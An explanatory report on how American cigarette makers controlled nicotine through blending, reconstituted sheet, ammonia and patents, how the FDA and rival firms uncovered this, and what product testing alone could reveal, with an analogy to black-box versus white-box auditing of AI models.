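# Nicotine control and cigarette additives: what testing a product on sale could not reveal, and what this suggests for AI models

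## What cigarette makers could control, and what was public before 1994

Nicotine is a drug made in the leaves of the tobacco plant, and it is the main reason smokers find it hard to stop. Manufacturers' choices at nearly every stage, from buying leaf to placing holes in the filter, affect how much nicotine a cigarette holds and how much reaches the smoker. The large American companies made such choices for decades while denying that they "controlled" nicotine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) investigated the companies between 1994 and 1996 and concluded that they did control it. Cigarettes had been on open sale the whole time, and anyone with a laboratory could take one apart, so the episode bears on how much outsiders can learn about a product from the product itself. People now ask the same question about AI models, which the public can query freely but mostly cannot inspect.

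### From leaf to finished cigarette

American cigarette makers blend flue-cured leaf, air-cured burley, Oriental leaf and a sheet made from tobacco waste. These ingredients differ widely in nicotine content. Leaves near the top of a plant also usually contain more nicotine than leaves near the bottom. Alexander Spears of the Lorillard company published figures in 1981, reproduced in FDA's *Nicotine in Cigarettes and Smokeless Tobacco Is a Drug* (1996), showing 3.65% nicotine in upper-stalk burley, 3.26% in upper-stalk flue-cured leaf, 0.95% in Oriental leaf and 0.85% in the sheet.

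Leaf blending, the mixing of tobaccos of different types and stalk positions, sets the nicotine level whether or not the blender intends it to. Replacing Oriental leaf with upper-stalk burley in 15% of the blend raises the whole blend's nicotine content by about 0.4 percentage points. Spears reported a gap of the same size between regular cigarettes (1.8% nicotine) and those with the lowest tar (2.2%).

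Cigarette makers could also influence nicotine levels before blending. In the 1960s the US Department of Agriculture began a programme, considerably influenced by the cigarette companies, that set minimum and maximum nicotine levels for tobacco varieties and drove out the low-nicotine ones. Buyers then chose leaf partly by stalk position, and Brown & Williamson did not dispute the FDA's finding that this was the first thing its buyers looked for. The companies denied that nicotine was a principal criterion in buying leaf, but the FDA found this hard to reconcile with the consistency of the finished product. Nicotine in leaf from a single area can vary by as much as 100% from year to year, yet according to the agency, the amount commercial cigarettes deliver is consistent to a tenth of 1%.

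Reconstituted tobacco, a sheet made from tobacco stems, scraps and dust, makes up about 15% to 25% of the tobacco in a cigarette. Until the 1940s, cigarette makers threw this waste away. David Kessler, who headed the FDA during its investigation, told Congress in his *Statement on Nicotine-Containing Cigarettes* (1994) that companies learned in the 1940s and 1950s to turn it into usable sheet, apparently just to save money on leaf. But manufacturing the sheet also let factories choose its composition. One supplier's standard product contained 0.7% to 1.0% nicotine, and the supplier offered to raise that to as much as 3.5%.

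Makers also use additives, meaning any substance other than tobacco. The review *Cigarette Smoke, Bacteria, Mold, Microbial Toxins, and Chronic Lung Inflammation* lists several, including casings (flavourings such as licorice and honey applied to the tobacco), humectants, which keep it moist, menthol, which softens the irritation of the smoke, and ammonia. Makers can also add nicotine. The companies held patents on adding it to the tobacco, the filter or the wrapper, on extracting it, and on moving it from one batch of leaf to another, though Kessler warned that a patent does not prove that anyone uses the process.

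Finally, manufacturers could change the filter and the paper. A filter traps some of the smoke particles, and tiny holes in the filter or porous paper around the tobacco let in air that dilutes each puff. These features change the smoke without changing the nicotine in the tobacco, and they may reduce some substances in the smoke more than others. For instance, filter researchers found that holes placed where the filter meets the tobacco left the most nicotine in the smoke.

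### Content, yield and the form of the nicotine

A cigarette's "nicotine level" can mean two different quantities, which are often confused. Nicotine content is the amount in the tobacco, often given as a percentage of weight. Nicotine yield is the amount in the smoke that a standard smoking machine collects. *The Changing Cigarette* (Hoffmann and Hoffmann, 2001) uses "tar" to mean the particulate matter in the smoke that such a machine generates; published ratings list nicotine separately.

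One cigarette can contain more nicotine than another but yield less on a smoking machine. Brown & Williamson launched an ultra-low-tar brand called Barclay in 1981. Tests the next year found 12.80 mg of nicotine in the tobacco of each Barclay, against 7.92 mg in a regular Lucky Strike. On the smoking machine, Barclay yielded 0.15 mg and Lucky Strike 1.46 mg. Both sets of figures are correct, so which cigarette was "lower in nicotine" depended on whether a smoker compared content or yield.

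Official documents do not always distinguish nicotine yield from nicotine content. The proposed rule in FDA's *Tobacco Product Standard for Nicotine Yield of Cigarettes* (2025) would limit content, despite its title. The cap would be 0.70 mg of nicotine per gram of tobacco, according to the US Small Business Administration Office of Advocacy's *Advocacy Files Comment Letter on FDA’s Nicotine Yield Proposed Rule* (2025). That is 0.07% by weight, compared with 2.69% in Barclay's tobacco.

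Nicotine also comes in more than one chemical form. Most of the nicotine in leaf is bound up in salts. Free-base nicotine, also called "free" or "extractable" nicotine in company documents, lacks the added proton that nicotine carries in a salt, and it evaporates and crosses membranes more easily. The more alkaline the smoke (the higher its pH), the larger the share of its nicotine in free-base form. Ammonia is alkaline, so a maker can raise that share without changing the nicotine content by adding ammonia or a compound that releases it. The industry called this ammonia technology. The chemistry of the tobacco does not establish whether this gives smokers more nicotine or gives it to them faster.

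Nicotine manipulation means deliberately setting the amount or chemical form of nicotine in a cigarette. The companies disputed that the term described what they did. Their joint submission to the FDA said they did not independently control the nicotine content of any blend. They also argued that when a blend was richer in nicotine, the reason was flavour. The agency accepted that makers blend for flavour, among other things, but replied that the companies' claims conflict, since a company can hardly raise nicotine for taste without controlling it.

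### What an outsider could find out

Before 1994, the public could learn about the nicotine in cigarettes from advertisements, patents, and the trade and technical press. Advertisements had carried each brand's tar and nicotine ratings for about 25 years, under an agreement between the companies and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency. Spears told a symposium in 1975 that a maker could "manipulate" the yield of a cigarette anywhere between about 0.1 mg and 4 mg, and his 1981 paper stated that the lowest-tar cigarettes used a blend significantly richer in nicotine.

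Some of this was public even earlier. In 1957 Stephen Wrather, a tobacco official at the Department of Agriculture, testified to Congress that manufacturers had "moved up the stalk" for their new filter cigarettes, meaning they had switched to leaf with more nicotine. The hearing record also includes a *Consumer Reports* analysis in which regular-size cigarettes with filters contained more nicotine on average than those without.

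So outsiders could have known that makers were able to adjust nicotine, and even that some did. They mostly lacked evidence linking a technique to a particular brand, and direct evidence of why it was used. The U.S. Congress' *Comprehensive Smoking Education Act* (1984) required makers to give the government a yearly list of ingredients added to tobacco. This was the one official disclosure about additives, and it did little to help because the list named no company or brand and the law kept it confidential. According to Kessler, most people still assumed in 1994 that nicotine was in cigarettes solely because it occurs naturally in tobacco.

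### Why purpose mattered in law

The lack of public evidence about the makers' intent was also a legal obstacle. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act's definition of a drug includes any article, other than food, "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". To regulate cigarettes under that clause, the FDA had to show that nicotine affects the body, which was the easier part to show by the 1990s, and that the makers intended it to. Kessler told Congress that the agency had not regulated most tobacco products partly because, with certain exceptions, it had lacked enough evidence of intent.

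"Intended" has a wider meaning here than in ordinary speech. The FDA held that it need not take a manufacturer's word about its own aims, and that it could infer intent from objective evidence of three kinds, any one of which would do:

- A reasonable manufacturer would foresee that people will use the product for its drug effects.
- Consumers do in fact use it predominantly for those effects. (The agency cited studies that put the share of smokers addicted to nicotine at 77% to 92%.)
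- The manufacturer's own statements, research and actions reveal that it has such use in mind or designs the product for it.

The agency rejected the narrower view that only a company's promotional claims count.

Design intent is stricter than this legal test. It is the purpose for which a maker gave a product a property, as distinct from the property itself and its effect. The FDA itself noted that a company selling an old-fashioned full-strength cigarette, with no special step taken to set its nicotine, could still meet the legal test if it knew why people bought it. The agency therefore did not strictly need evidence that makers had adjusted nicotine on purpose, which was the part of the case that outsiders found hardest to get.

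### From 1994 to 1996

When Kessler first testified, he was careful to say that companies "may" intend to keep smokers addicted, and that the FDA did not yet have all the evidence it needed. The public record then grew quickly.

- 25 March 1994: Kessler tells a House subcommittee that the amount of nicotine in a cigarette appears to be there by design.
- 14 April 1994: William Campbell, president of Philip Morris, concedes to the same subcommittee that the company's Merit Ultima, an ultra-light cigarette, has a blend richer in nicotine than regular Merit. He says that it is there for taste.
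- 21 June 1994: Kessler quotes to the subcommittee from a Brown & Williamson handbook for leaf blenders, which explains that ammonia frees nicotine.
- 23 June 1994: Thomas Sandefur, chief executive of Brown & Williamson, confirms that the use of ammonia is widespread in the industry.
- July and August 1995: Philip Morris research papers on nicotine appear in the *Congressional Record*.
- 11 August 1995: FDA's *Analysis Regarding The Food and Drug Administration’s Jurisdiction Over Nicotine-Containing Cigarettes* (1995) sets out a provisional finding that nicotine in cigarettes is a drug, and invites comment.
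- 18 October 1995: the *Wall Street Journal* describes two internal Brown & Williamson reports on ammonia, one of them an analysis of its competitor's Marlboro.
- February and March 1996: Ian Uydess and William Farone, both former Philip Morris scientists, give written accounts of how makers set nicotine levels.
- 28 August 1996: the FDA publishes its final determination that nicotine is a drug and that cigarettes are devices for delivering it.

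In March 2000 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the determination, ruling that Congress had precluded the FDA from regulating tobacco. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor (2000), in *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation*, noted that the agency had expressly disavowed this authority until 1996. The dispute was over what Congress had meant. Seth Waxman, representing the government, pointed out in *Reply Brief for the Petitioners* that the companies were not challenging the findings behind the FDA's conclusion about their intent. That litigation choice was not an admission, but it means the ruling is not evidence against the findings. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority over tobacco in 2009 (Tobacco Control Laws, *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson*).

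### Four questions, and their AI counterparts

Arguments about nicotine often confuse four questions: what is in the product (composition), how it got there (process), why the maker put it there (purpose), and what it does to the user (effect). In Barclay's case, answering one did not answer the others. A chemist could measure 2.69% nicotine in its tobacco, but could not tell from that percentage alone whether the nicotine came from upper-stalk leaf, enriched sheet or a spray. Sandefur told Congress that his company used high-nicotine blends in low-tar cigarettes for better taste, while the FDA concluded from the industry's internal papers that such blends served to keep the drug effect. An FTC investigation found that people drew in considerably more than the 0.15 mg measured by machine, because actual smoking interfered with the air channels in the filter.

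The same questions arise for an AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, though the terms are different. A model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it responds. Its training data are the text, ratings and other material used to set those weights. Black-box testing means studying a product or model only through its inputs and outputs. A tester enters prompts and reads the replies, much as a smoking machine draws on a cigarette and collects the smoke. White-box access means access to the weights and the model's internal computations. The nearest equivalent for a cigarette is slitting the paper and analyzing the tobacco. Outside-the-box access means access to the records around a model, such as training data, code, internal test results and documentation. In the tobacco case, the equivalent records were blend recipes and research memoranda. Anyone who bought a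 pack of cigarettes could open one up, whereas people who use a commercial AI model usually get only its replies, although some developers publish their weights.

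## What chemists found in cigarettes they bought

The FDA's laboratory in St. Louis checked the potency and purity of medicines, and during the tobacco investigation it also analysed cigarettes. Kessler described the results ten years later, when he testified for the government in its lawsuit against the tobacco companies. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Written Direct Examination of Dr. David A. Kessler* (2004) sets out the two findings he considered most significant.

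### The St. Louis tests

In one test the chemists checked whether each cigarette contained the same amount of nicotine, as they would check the dose in tablets. The US Pharmacopeia, which sets quality standards for American drugs, limits how much the dose may vary from tablet to tablet. Nicotine varied about as little between cigarettes as a drug does between tablets, and the variation was within the Pharmacopeia's limit.

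Kessler took this as a sign of tight control. His testimony gives no figures for the variation, so it is hard to say by how wide a margin the cigarettes passed. Some of the uniformity also comes from ordinary manufacturing. A factory shreds and mixes leaf from many plants before rolling, so two cigarettes from the same pack would be alike even if nobody was controlling the nicotine. But mixing one batch cannot cancel the large differences in nicotine between harvests, so the steadiness of brands from year to year, which the FDA also relied on, is better evidence that somebody was choosing the level.

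The second finding concerned Merit, a Philip Morris brand sold in several strengths. The FDA's final determination, printed in the Federal Register (1996), gives the nicotine content of the tobacco in three of them: 1.46% in Merit Filter 100's, 1.67% in Merit Ultra Lights 100's, and 1.99% in Merit Ultima 100's, which had the lowest tar rating of the three. Gram for gram, the tobacco in Ultima 100's had about 36% more nicotine than the tobacco in the regular Filter 100's. Philip Morris did not challenge these figures.

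The company said nicotine in low-tar cigarettes had not fallen as fast as tar because filters reduce the two by different amounts, which slightly raises the ratio of nicotine to tar. It denied that Merit Ultra Lights was an example of manipulation. Its explanation of filters may well be right, but it applies to nicotine yield, the amount in the smoke. The Merit figures are for nicotine in the unlit tobacco, which filters do not affect.

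So Philip Morris must have put something different into Merit Ultima, but the nicotine percentages are not enough to tell what. Ultima's tobacco contained 0.53 percentage points more nicotine than regular Merit's. Going by the leaf figures that Spears published in 1981, the company could have added that much by replacing Oriental leaf with upper-stalk burley in just under 20% of the blend. It could also have left the leaf alone and enriched the reconstituted sheet. If sheet made up a fifth of the blend, raising its nicotine from 0.85% to 3.5% (the highest strength that one supplier offered) would add the same 0.53 points. A chemist who grinds up the whole rod of tobacco gets the same number either way. The FDA concluded that the method was leaf blending, but it learned this by visiting Philip Morris and asking for its formulas.

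### A trend in the Trade Commission's data

Spears had told Congress that there was "easy proof" that nobody manipulated nicotine. He said that the FTC's tar and nicotine ratings, weighted by sales, had fallen in parallel and by the same amount from the 1950s to the 1990s, because nicotine follows tar.

The FDA asked the Commission for the numbers. The Commission's database went back to 1982, and from that year on the sales-weighted nicotine rating had risen while the tar rating had fallen. Nicotine had also risen within the lowest-tar group of cigarettes. These data contradicted Spears's claim that nicotine simply follows tar. He could still have been right about the long run, since nicotine could have risen after 1982 and still been lower than in the 1950s.

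A sales-weighted average counts each brand in proportion to its sales, so the average nicotine yield could have risen because makers raised the yield of their brands or because smokers moved to brands that already yielded more. The rise within the lowest-tar group makes the second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because smokers can also switch brands within a group. Better filters do little to explain the rise, since a filter that took out more tar than nicotine would still take out some nicotine. Kessler claimed only that the data suggested the companies "might be" manipulating nicotine, which seems about right.

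All of this came from public figures, which makers printed in their advertisements. The Commission had never looked for a rise in the ratio of nicotine to tar in lighter cigarettes, and according to Kessler the finding was news to its staff. Donald Johnston, the head of American Tobacco, told Congress that the Commission had encouraged makers to publish the ratings because consumers might want them. Someone choosing between two brands doesn't need to know how the ratio changed over a decade, so nobody had checked the figures for a trend.

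### How rivals took Marlboro apart

Other cigarette makers had reason to ask why Marlboro was succeeding. Philip Morris's sales rose sharply between 1965 and 1974, and its Marlboro brand took market share from R.J. Reynolds's leading brand, Winston. "We couldn't figure out what the success of Marlboro was," David Bernick, a lawyer for Brown & Williamson, told a jury in 1998 in Minnesota's lawsuit against the industry.

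The Spokesman-Review's *Ammonia Revealed As 'Marlboro Secret'*, a report from that trial, describes a 1973 Reynolds report that compared Marlboro with Winston over time. Tar and nicotine had fallen by two-thirds in both brands. Free nicotine (the free-base form) had also fallen by two-thirds in Winston, but it had stayed about the same in Marlboro. The free share of Marlboro's nicotine had therefore roughly tripled, while Winston's had not changed.

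The official ratings could not have shown this. Freedman (1995), in *Tobacco Firm Shows How Ammonia Spurs Delivery of Nicotine*, quotes Jack Henningfield, a pharmacologist at the National Institute on Drug Abuse, as explaining that the smoking machine makers used for the ratings measures only total nicotine. Two cigarettes with the same total but very different free-base shares therefore get the same score. By that measure, the nicotine ratings of Marlboro and Winston would have declined together.

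Reynolds's scientists also learned that Philip Morris had started using ammoniated tobacco in 1965 and had increased its use until 1974. The trial report does not explain how they learned the date. A company can tell when a competitor's cigarettes change by buying and analysing them year after year, but not from a single pack. The report that recommended copying Marlboro still came eight years after the change, even though Reynolds had experimented with ammonia since the 1950s. Reynolds put ammoniated tobacco into Camel Filter in the mid-1970s and into Winston in 1979.

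In 1995 Robert Suber, a Reynolds scientist, told Freedman that the company had no way to measure free nicotine, which he called a theoretical thing. His statement is compatible with the 1973 figures if those were estimates calculated from something else, such as smoke pH. If so, Reynolds trusted the estimates enough to change its products.

Brown & Williamson took much longer. Its internal paper *History of Ammonia Technology* describes one of the clues that delayed its chemists. The paper is unsigned and undated, but it refers to later sections of "the handbook" and mentions a change in Philip Morris's factories around December 1987. It is probably a draft chapter of the handbook that Brown & Williamson gave its leaf blenders in 1991.

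Tobacco laboratories measure total sugar and also "reducing" sugars, such as glucose and fructose, which react readily with ammonia. The gap between the two figures was unusually wide in Philip Morris brands, and Brown & Williamson's chemists wondered about it for many years. They eventually found that the blends contained a lot of sucrose (table sugar), which is not a reducing sugar and barely reacts with ammonia. According to the paper, the sucrose made sense as part of a design. Ammonia moved out of the reconstituted sheet into the rest of the tobacco and used up the reducing sugars there, while the sucrose survived to make the smoke from burley leaf less alkaline, which gave it an acceptable taste. The chemists had the sugar measurements all along, but they could not interpret them until they knew how ammonia behaves in a blend.

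From 1987 to 1989 Brown & Williamson studied Marlboro king-size under the code name Project Adverb. *2000 Tobacco Industry Projects*, a catalogue of the industry's code-named work, gives its aim as finding out which features of Marlboro's tobacco gave its smoke better sensory qualities. The project found that Philip Morris used diammonium phosphate (DAP), a salt that releases ammonia, and urea in its cheaper paper-style sheet. Philip Morris used ammonia and DAP in its older "band-cast" sheet, made by drying a slurry of ground stems and dust on a steel belt. The project also found that the company used ammonium carbonate to expand leaf so that the leaf filled more space. J. H. Lauterbach and R. R. Johnson reported on 10 October 1989 that "controlled ammonia processing" was the soul of Marlboro. Reynolds had dated Philip Morris's first use of ammoniated tobacco to 1965, 24 years earlier.

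The company continued its work, and a strategy memo in December 1991 set the goal of "beating Marlboro". On 23 October 1992, scientists and marketing staff completed a report on Marlboro around the world, with 46 pages of text and dozens of charts and tables. According to Freedman, it concluded that ammonia technology "remains the key factor" among everything Philip Morris did to the cigarette. The report also cites an experiment in which the level of free nicotine in the band-cast sheet almost tripled once the sheet was inside an actual Marlboro, because the sheet's ammonia released nicotine from the surrounding leaf.

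The 1992 report also found that sugar had risen from 9.5% to 12.3% of Marlboro's blend within a few years. After 1988, two humectants had also increased, glycerine by 15% and propylene glycol by 36%. The report did not explain the extra sugar. The FDA believed that makers often add sugar to smooth smoke that extra nicotine has made harsh, but the Marlboro measurement doesn't favor that explanation over any other.

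According to the Federal Register, a competitor's analysis found that acetaldehyde, a substance in smoke, had risen by 40% in Marlboro king-size between 1982 and 1991. In 1982, Philip Morris researchers had looked for the combination of acetaldehyde and nicotine that was most reinforcing, meaning most likely to make the user take it again. When the FDA cited this research, the company replied that the average level of acetaldehyde in cigarettes was declining. The competitor's figure is some evidence that this decline did not extend to Marlboro. It is not evidence that Philip Morris raised acetaldehyde on purpose, and the FDA did not base its argument on that claim.

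### What the rivals knew that public chemists did not

A university chemist could have bought the same packs as Reynolds and Brown & Williamson. One thing the companies had in addition was a puzzle. They knew that Marlboro was outselling everything and they wanted to know why, so they could ignore the differences between brands that did not track sales. A chemist with no such puzzle faces a cigarette with a great many measurable properties and no reason to graph one of them rather than another. (They also had money. Brown & Williamson told Freedman that it had spent a great deal on its reports and that competitors would find them invaluable.)

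Brown & Williamson also made cigarettes, and some of its most important conclusions came from that knowledge rather than from the laboratory. *History of Ammonia Technology* gives an example. From 1973 Philip Morris used a paper-style sheet that was cheaper to manufacture, and over several years it grew to about 70% of the sheet in the company's blends. But Philip Morris never got rid of the older, more expensive band-cast sheet. Brown & Williamson's people knew what each process cost, and they inferred from this business decision that the older sheet must do something for Marlboro that the cheaper one could not. An outsider might have measured both kinds of sheet accurately and seen nothing strange in finding them together.

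The chemists also knew from the trade that a single pack might not represent a brand. In the last stages before Philip Morris stopped using ammonium carbonate expansion in the United States, only its Louisville factory still made Marlboro that way, while its factories in Richmond and North Carolina used a different process. Smokers in two states could therefore have bought packs of Marlboro that looked the same but were made differently.

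Marlboro and Winston differ in leaf, sheet, sugar, paper and filter all at once, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of any one of them. A manufacturer can do this by building test cigarettes to order. Brown & Williamson developed its own ammoniated sheet, CPCL, to match Philip Morris's band-cast sheet, and made an experimental cigarette entirely from CPCL. In that cigarette, 22% of the nicotine in the tobacco passed into the smoke, compared with 12% to 15% for ordinary tobacco. The test separates the sheet's effect from that of everything else in a blend, but the figure can't be applied directly to Marlboro because nobody sells a cigarette made only of sheet.

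The companies could also ask smokers. According to Brown & Williamson's leaf blenders' handbook, a cigarette with 9% CPCL had "higher impact" than the same blend without it. According to an internal memo of January 1993, smokers on test panels had noticed improvements in a version of Kool, a menthol brand, to which the company had applied a mild form of ammonia technology. Companies in the industry routinely studied each other's cigarettes. The catalogue of code names lists a Philip Morris Europe project of 1986 and 1987 to find out whether Camels and Winstons sold in different countries had flavourings in the filter or the tobacco, and an American Tobacco project to test new cigarettes on consumers against Marlboro Lights and three other brands.

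The chemists seem to have been right that Marlboro contained ammonia compounds and that these changed the nicotine in the sheet. Their conclusion that ammonia made Marlboro sell is less certain. Philip Morris relaunched Marlboro in 1954 with a new box and cowboys in the advertising, and made the cowboy its only "Marlboro Man" in 1963, around the time it introduced DAP. *History of Ammonia Technology* gives some credit to "a masterful advertising campaign". Channing Robertson, a chemical engineer who testified for Minnesota, pointed out that the order in which companies adopted ammonia matches their later market shares, but that is a correlation across a handful of companies. The panels are better evidence, but they recorded which cigarette people preferred, so they could not easily separate a nicotine effect from a nicer taste. The 1992 report does not separate the two, and lists free nicotine,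 better flavour and less harsh smoke together among the benefits of ammonia.

The rivals also didn't know why Philip Morris had started using ammonia. The blenders' handbook says "We don't know for sure" whether Marlboro's taste changed "by design or by accident". Two former Philip Morris employees later told Freedman that the band-cast sheet had kept falling apart during processing, and that the company found DAP held it together by releasing pectin, a natural glue in tobacco. If they were right, Philip Morris first added ammonia to Marlboro for reasons unrelated to nicotine or taste, whatever uses the company found for ammonia later.

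### Additions that leave little or no trace

Brown & Williamson's chemists could not always find the ingredients of their own products. *History of Ammonia Technology* reports that when they coated burley leaf with sugar and dried it again, they could never recover all the sugar they had added. The weight was still there, but much of the sugar had reacted with ammonia to form other compounds and "no longer analyzes as sugar". The loss was greatest when the coating consisted mainly of reducing sugars.

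Finding the products of the reaction in a cigarette does not prove that anyone added ammonia, although an unusually large quantity would be a hint. Tobacco naturally contains ammonia and sugars, which react without any factory treatment. Brown & Williamson found small amounts of the deoxyfructosazines, which form in this way, in flue-cured leaf that it had simply bought. The paper presents the natural reaction as an advantage, saying of the technology, "We simply enhance what we have had all the time."

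Nicotine can also end up somewhere other than where the maker put it. When the company's chemists picked the band-cast sheet out of Philip Morris cigarettes, they found that it had more nicotine than any other part of the blend, often twice as much. An outsider who measured this accurately might reasonably, but wrongly, suspect that the factory had sprayed nicotine on the sheet. According to the paper, ammonia in the sheet had drawn the extra nicotine from the leaf around it.

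Other additions cannot be detected because they are so small. At the hearing of 14 April 1994, transcribed in Frontline's *Nicotine and Tobacco*, Andrew Tisch, the head of Lorillard, described two ways a little extra nicotine got into the company's cigarettes. Lorillard used alcohol in manufacturing, and federal rules required the supplier to make it undrinkable by adding a small amount of nicotine. Some flavourings also included tobacco extract. Tisch said that the nicotine from both sources together was too small to be measured in the finished product. Johnston, speaking for American Tobacco, said the alcohol added 3 to 5 parts per million of nicotine by weight to blends that naturally contain 2% to 2.5%. That is at most one part added for every 4,000 already there.

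So little nicotine can hardly have mattered to a smoker, and chemists lost nothing important by missing it. But the case shows that a laboratory's inability to detect added nicotine does not mean that nobody added any. Federal regulations on alcohol, rather than any test of a cigarette, made this practice public.

A third possibility is that a maker takes nicotine out and puts it back. The companies told Congress that a factory washes the soluble part of the tobacco, including nicotine, out of the stems and scraps, forms the remaining fibre into a sheet, and returns the soluble part to it. Johnston said that American Tobacco's finished sheet held about 4% less nicotine than the tobacco that went in, and he and the other executives insisted that they returned only what they had removed. A product test is a weak check on this claim because nicotine extracted from another batch of leaf is the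 same molecule as nicotine from the sheet's own scraps, and a buyer does not know how much the scraps held to begin with. A sheet with 3.5% nicotine would stand out, but if a factory added only a few tenths of a percentage point, the sheet would look like one made from scraps with slightly more nicotine.

### Why tight control fits more than one purpose

Suppose a chemist overcomes all these difficulties and establishes that a maker controls its nicotine closely. How much the chemist can then infer about the maker's purpose depends on how likely the same result would be under each possible purpose. The example below uses invented numbers.

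Suppose that of 100 cigarette makers, 30 set nicotine for its drug effect, 50 set it for taste, and 20 pay no attention to it. The first two groups both try to hold the level steady, so suppose that 90% of the makers in each keep nicotine as uniform as the dose in a medicine, and that 5% of the inattentive makers do so by luck.

| Maker's aim (invented) | Makers | Chance of uniform nicotine | Makers with uniform nicotine |
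|---|---|---|---|
| Drug effect | 30 | 90% | 27 |
| Taste | 50 | 90% | 45 |
| None | 20 | 5% | 1 |

Now a laboratory tests one maker's cigarettes and finds that the nicotine is uniform. This raises the odds that the maker was controlling nicotine for some reason from 4 to 1 (80 to 20) to 72 to 1, so the test is very informative about control. But the odds of drug effect against taste were 30 to 50 before the test and are 27 to 45 after it, and both equal 3 to 5. By Bayes' rule, the new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the two likelihoods, which for drug effect and taste is 0.9 divided by 0.9, or 1.

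The Merit pattern, with the richest tobacco in the lightest cigarette, may be different. Suppose 80% of makers who want a drug effect would do this, because they need to keep the dose up, but only 40% of makers who want taste would, because the rest would restore the flavour some other way. The ratio is then 2, and the odds of drug effect to taste move from 3 to 5 to 6 to 5. The industry would have objected to the 40%, since Campbell and Sandefur both told Congress that the extra nicotine in their low-tar brands was there for taste. If makers who want taste are just as likely to do this, the 40% becomes 80% and the odds return to 3 to 5. Measuring the cigarette cannot show which figure is right.

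The FDA rejected the taste explanation using a different kind of evidence. For example, Philip Morris told the agency that it had studied flavour with an instrument called an olfactometer, and by its own account none of that work involved nicotine. This is much more likely if nicotine was not mainly there for flavour, so it is evidence against the taste explanation. But it is a fact about the company's research, and chemists could not have learned it by testing a pack of Merits.

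Chemical tests could still have provided more evidence about the maker's purpose than the uniformity test did. A maker who cares about taste has reason to keep sugars and other flavour ingredients steady too. If nicotine varied much less than those ingredients, that would be some evidence of a special interest in nicotine. If they were all equally steady, it would look more like ordinary quality control. Kessler's comparison of cigarettes with tablets cannot separate these two cases.

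### Testing shop-bought cigarettes now

Outside chemists can now do some of the work that rival companies once kept confidential. In *Method for the Determination of Ammonia in Mainstream Cigarette Smoke Using Ion Chromatography*, Watson, Feng and colleagues (2016) at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention bought cartons of 50 brands from five manufacturers and measured the ammonia in the smoke. Part of the ammonia travels in the smoke's droplets and part as gas, so the team put a glass-fibre pad behind the cigarette to trap the droplets and a plastic bag behind the pad to collect the gas. They washed the ammonia out of both with dilute acid and measured it. To check the method, they added known amounts of ammonia to the pad and the bag, and recovered between 87% and 105% of it.

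The chemists smoked seven samples of each brand by machine under each of two sets of conditions. The standard conditions were a 35-millilitre puff every 60 seconds, and the intense conditions were a 55-millilitre puff every 30 seconds with the filter's ventilation holes blocked. The brands delivered about 1 to 23 micrograms of ammonia per cigarette under standard conditions and about 38 to 70 under intense conditions, so a 23-fold spread between brands shrank to less than twofold. Much of the difference between brands in the standard test comes from how much air their filters let in rather than from the tobacco.

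Philip Morris brands had the highest average under both conditions, and the other manufacturers differed little from one another. This fits what Reynolds and Brown & Williamson had concluded decades earlier, but this evidence came from cartons bought locally and tested with a published method.

The results show less clearly what the makers had added. Watson and colleagues compared the smoke with their earlier measurements of the tobacco in the same brands, and calculated that only 0.1% to 2.1% of the ammonia in the tobacco reached the smoke under standard conditions, and 1.8% to 5.3% under intense ones. They think some of the rest reacts with sugars, as Brown & Williamson's chemists had found, the filter traps some, and some escapes from the burning end between puffs. Burning also creates ammonia from amino acids and nicotine, so some of the ammonia in smoke was never an additive. To work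 out the recipe from the smoke, a chemist would have to correct for all of this.

The team also wrote that their method could not establish whether more ammonia in the smoke goes with more free-base nicotine, or whether ammonia is the main thing that makes smoke alkaline. The paper relies on the industry's internal documents to explain how ammonia technology began, with Philip Morris's attempts to make a sturdier sheet.

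## Patents, import records, plant visits and informants

Cigarette makers have to disclose some of their work to governments to patent inventions and import leaf. Their employees may also later describe work that the companies did not disclose. The FDA used all of these sources in the formal investigation it opened on 28 February 1994. Kessler recalled in his U.S. Department of Justice testimony that two criminal investigators on the team, Gary Light and Tom Doyle, had advised him to look broadly and not to prejudge where the evidence might be.

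### The patents

The team began with patents, which anyone can read. On 25 March 1994 Kessler showed Congress charts of 33 of them. Eight were for adding nicotine to the tobacco, five for adding it to the filter, wrapper or other parts, eight for extracting it, three for adjusting its level by more advanced methods, and nine for new chemicals that resemble nicotine.

Patent 4,830,028 describes a way to add nicotine to low-tar cigarettes, which taste weak. Nicotine sprayed on tobacco by itself makes the smoke harsh, so the inventors combined it with levulinic acid, an organic acid, to form a salt that hides the harshness. The untreated tobacco in their example contained 1.66% nicotine. Adding 1% of the salt raised this to 2.05%, and larger amounts raised the nicotine content by up to 76%. Going by the 1% result, about 1.4% of the salt would have given the tobacco in regular Merit as much nicotine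 as the tobacco in Merit Ultima, so the salt was another possible way to produce the pattern that the St. Louis laboratory had found.

Patent 5,065,775 covers a way to concentrate nicotine and add it to other tobacco. The operator mixes a tobacco blend with water, removes the solids, and makes the remaining liquid more alkaline, which turns the nicotine into its free-base form. The solvent CFC-11 then extracts the nicotine and evaporates, leaving a concentrate. The operator washes some tobacco with water and adds the concentrate. In the patent's example, a blend that began with 2.3% nicotine ended with 5.2%.

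A third process, in patent 4,898,188, uses liquid carbon dioxide to carry nicotine from one type of leaf to another. In one example the nicotine in burley fell from 3.56% to 0.88%, while the nicotine in flue-cured leaf rose from 2.59% to 4.83%.

So the industry's engineers could set nicotine over a very wide range, at least in a laboratory. Kessler cautioned Congress that this did not show which processes the factories were using. Companies patent many things they never make, sometimes just to stop rivals from making them.

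Kessler used patent dates to answer an argument he expected from the companies, that they adjusted nicotine only to keep each brand in line with its advertised rating. He pointed out that the industry had obtained patents for adjusting nicotine in 1966, before the FTC adopted its first rules on disclosing the ratings.

The patents also contained statements about purpose, though many were ambiguous. One described the problem as keeping nicotine high enough for "the desired physiological activity, taste, and odor", which covers both the drug effect and the flavour. The levulinic acid patent mentioned "taste, strength, and satisfaction". Kessler argued that if companies added nicotine for its taste, they would not need to work so hard to hide that taste. He also noted that a Reynolds book on flavouring tobacco listed about a thousand flavourings and did not include nicotine. The companies could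 reply that an ingredient added for its taste, such as salt, can still be unpleasant in excess. Another patent is harder to read innocently, because it claimed that small doses of nicotine give pleasurable effects "resulting in the desire for additional doses".

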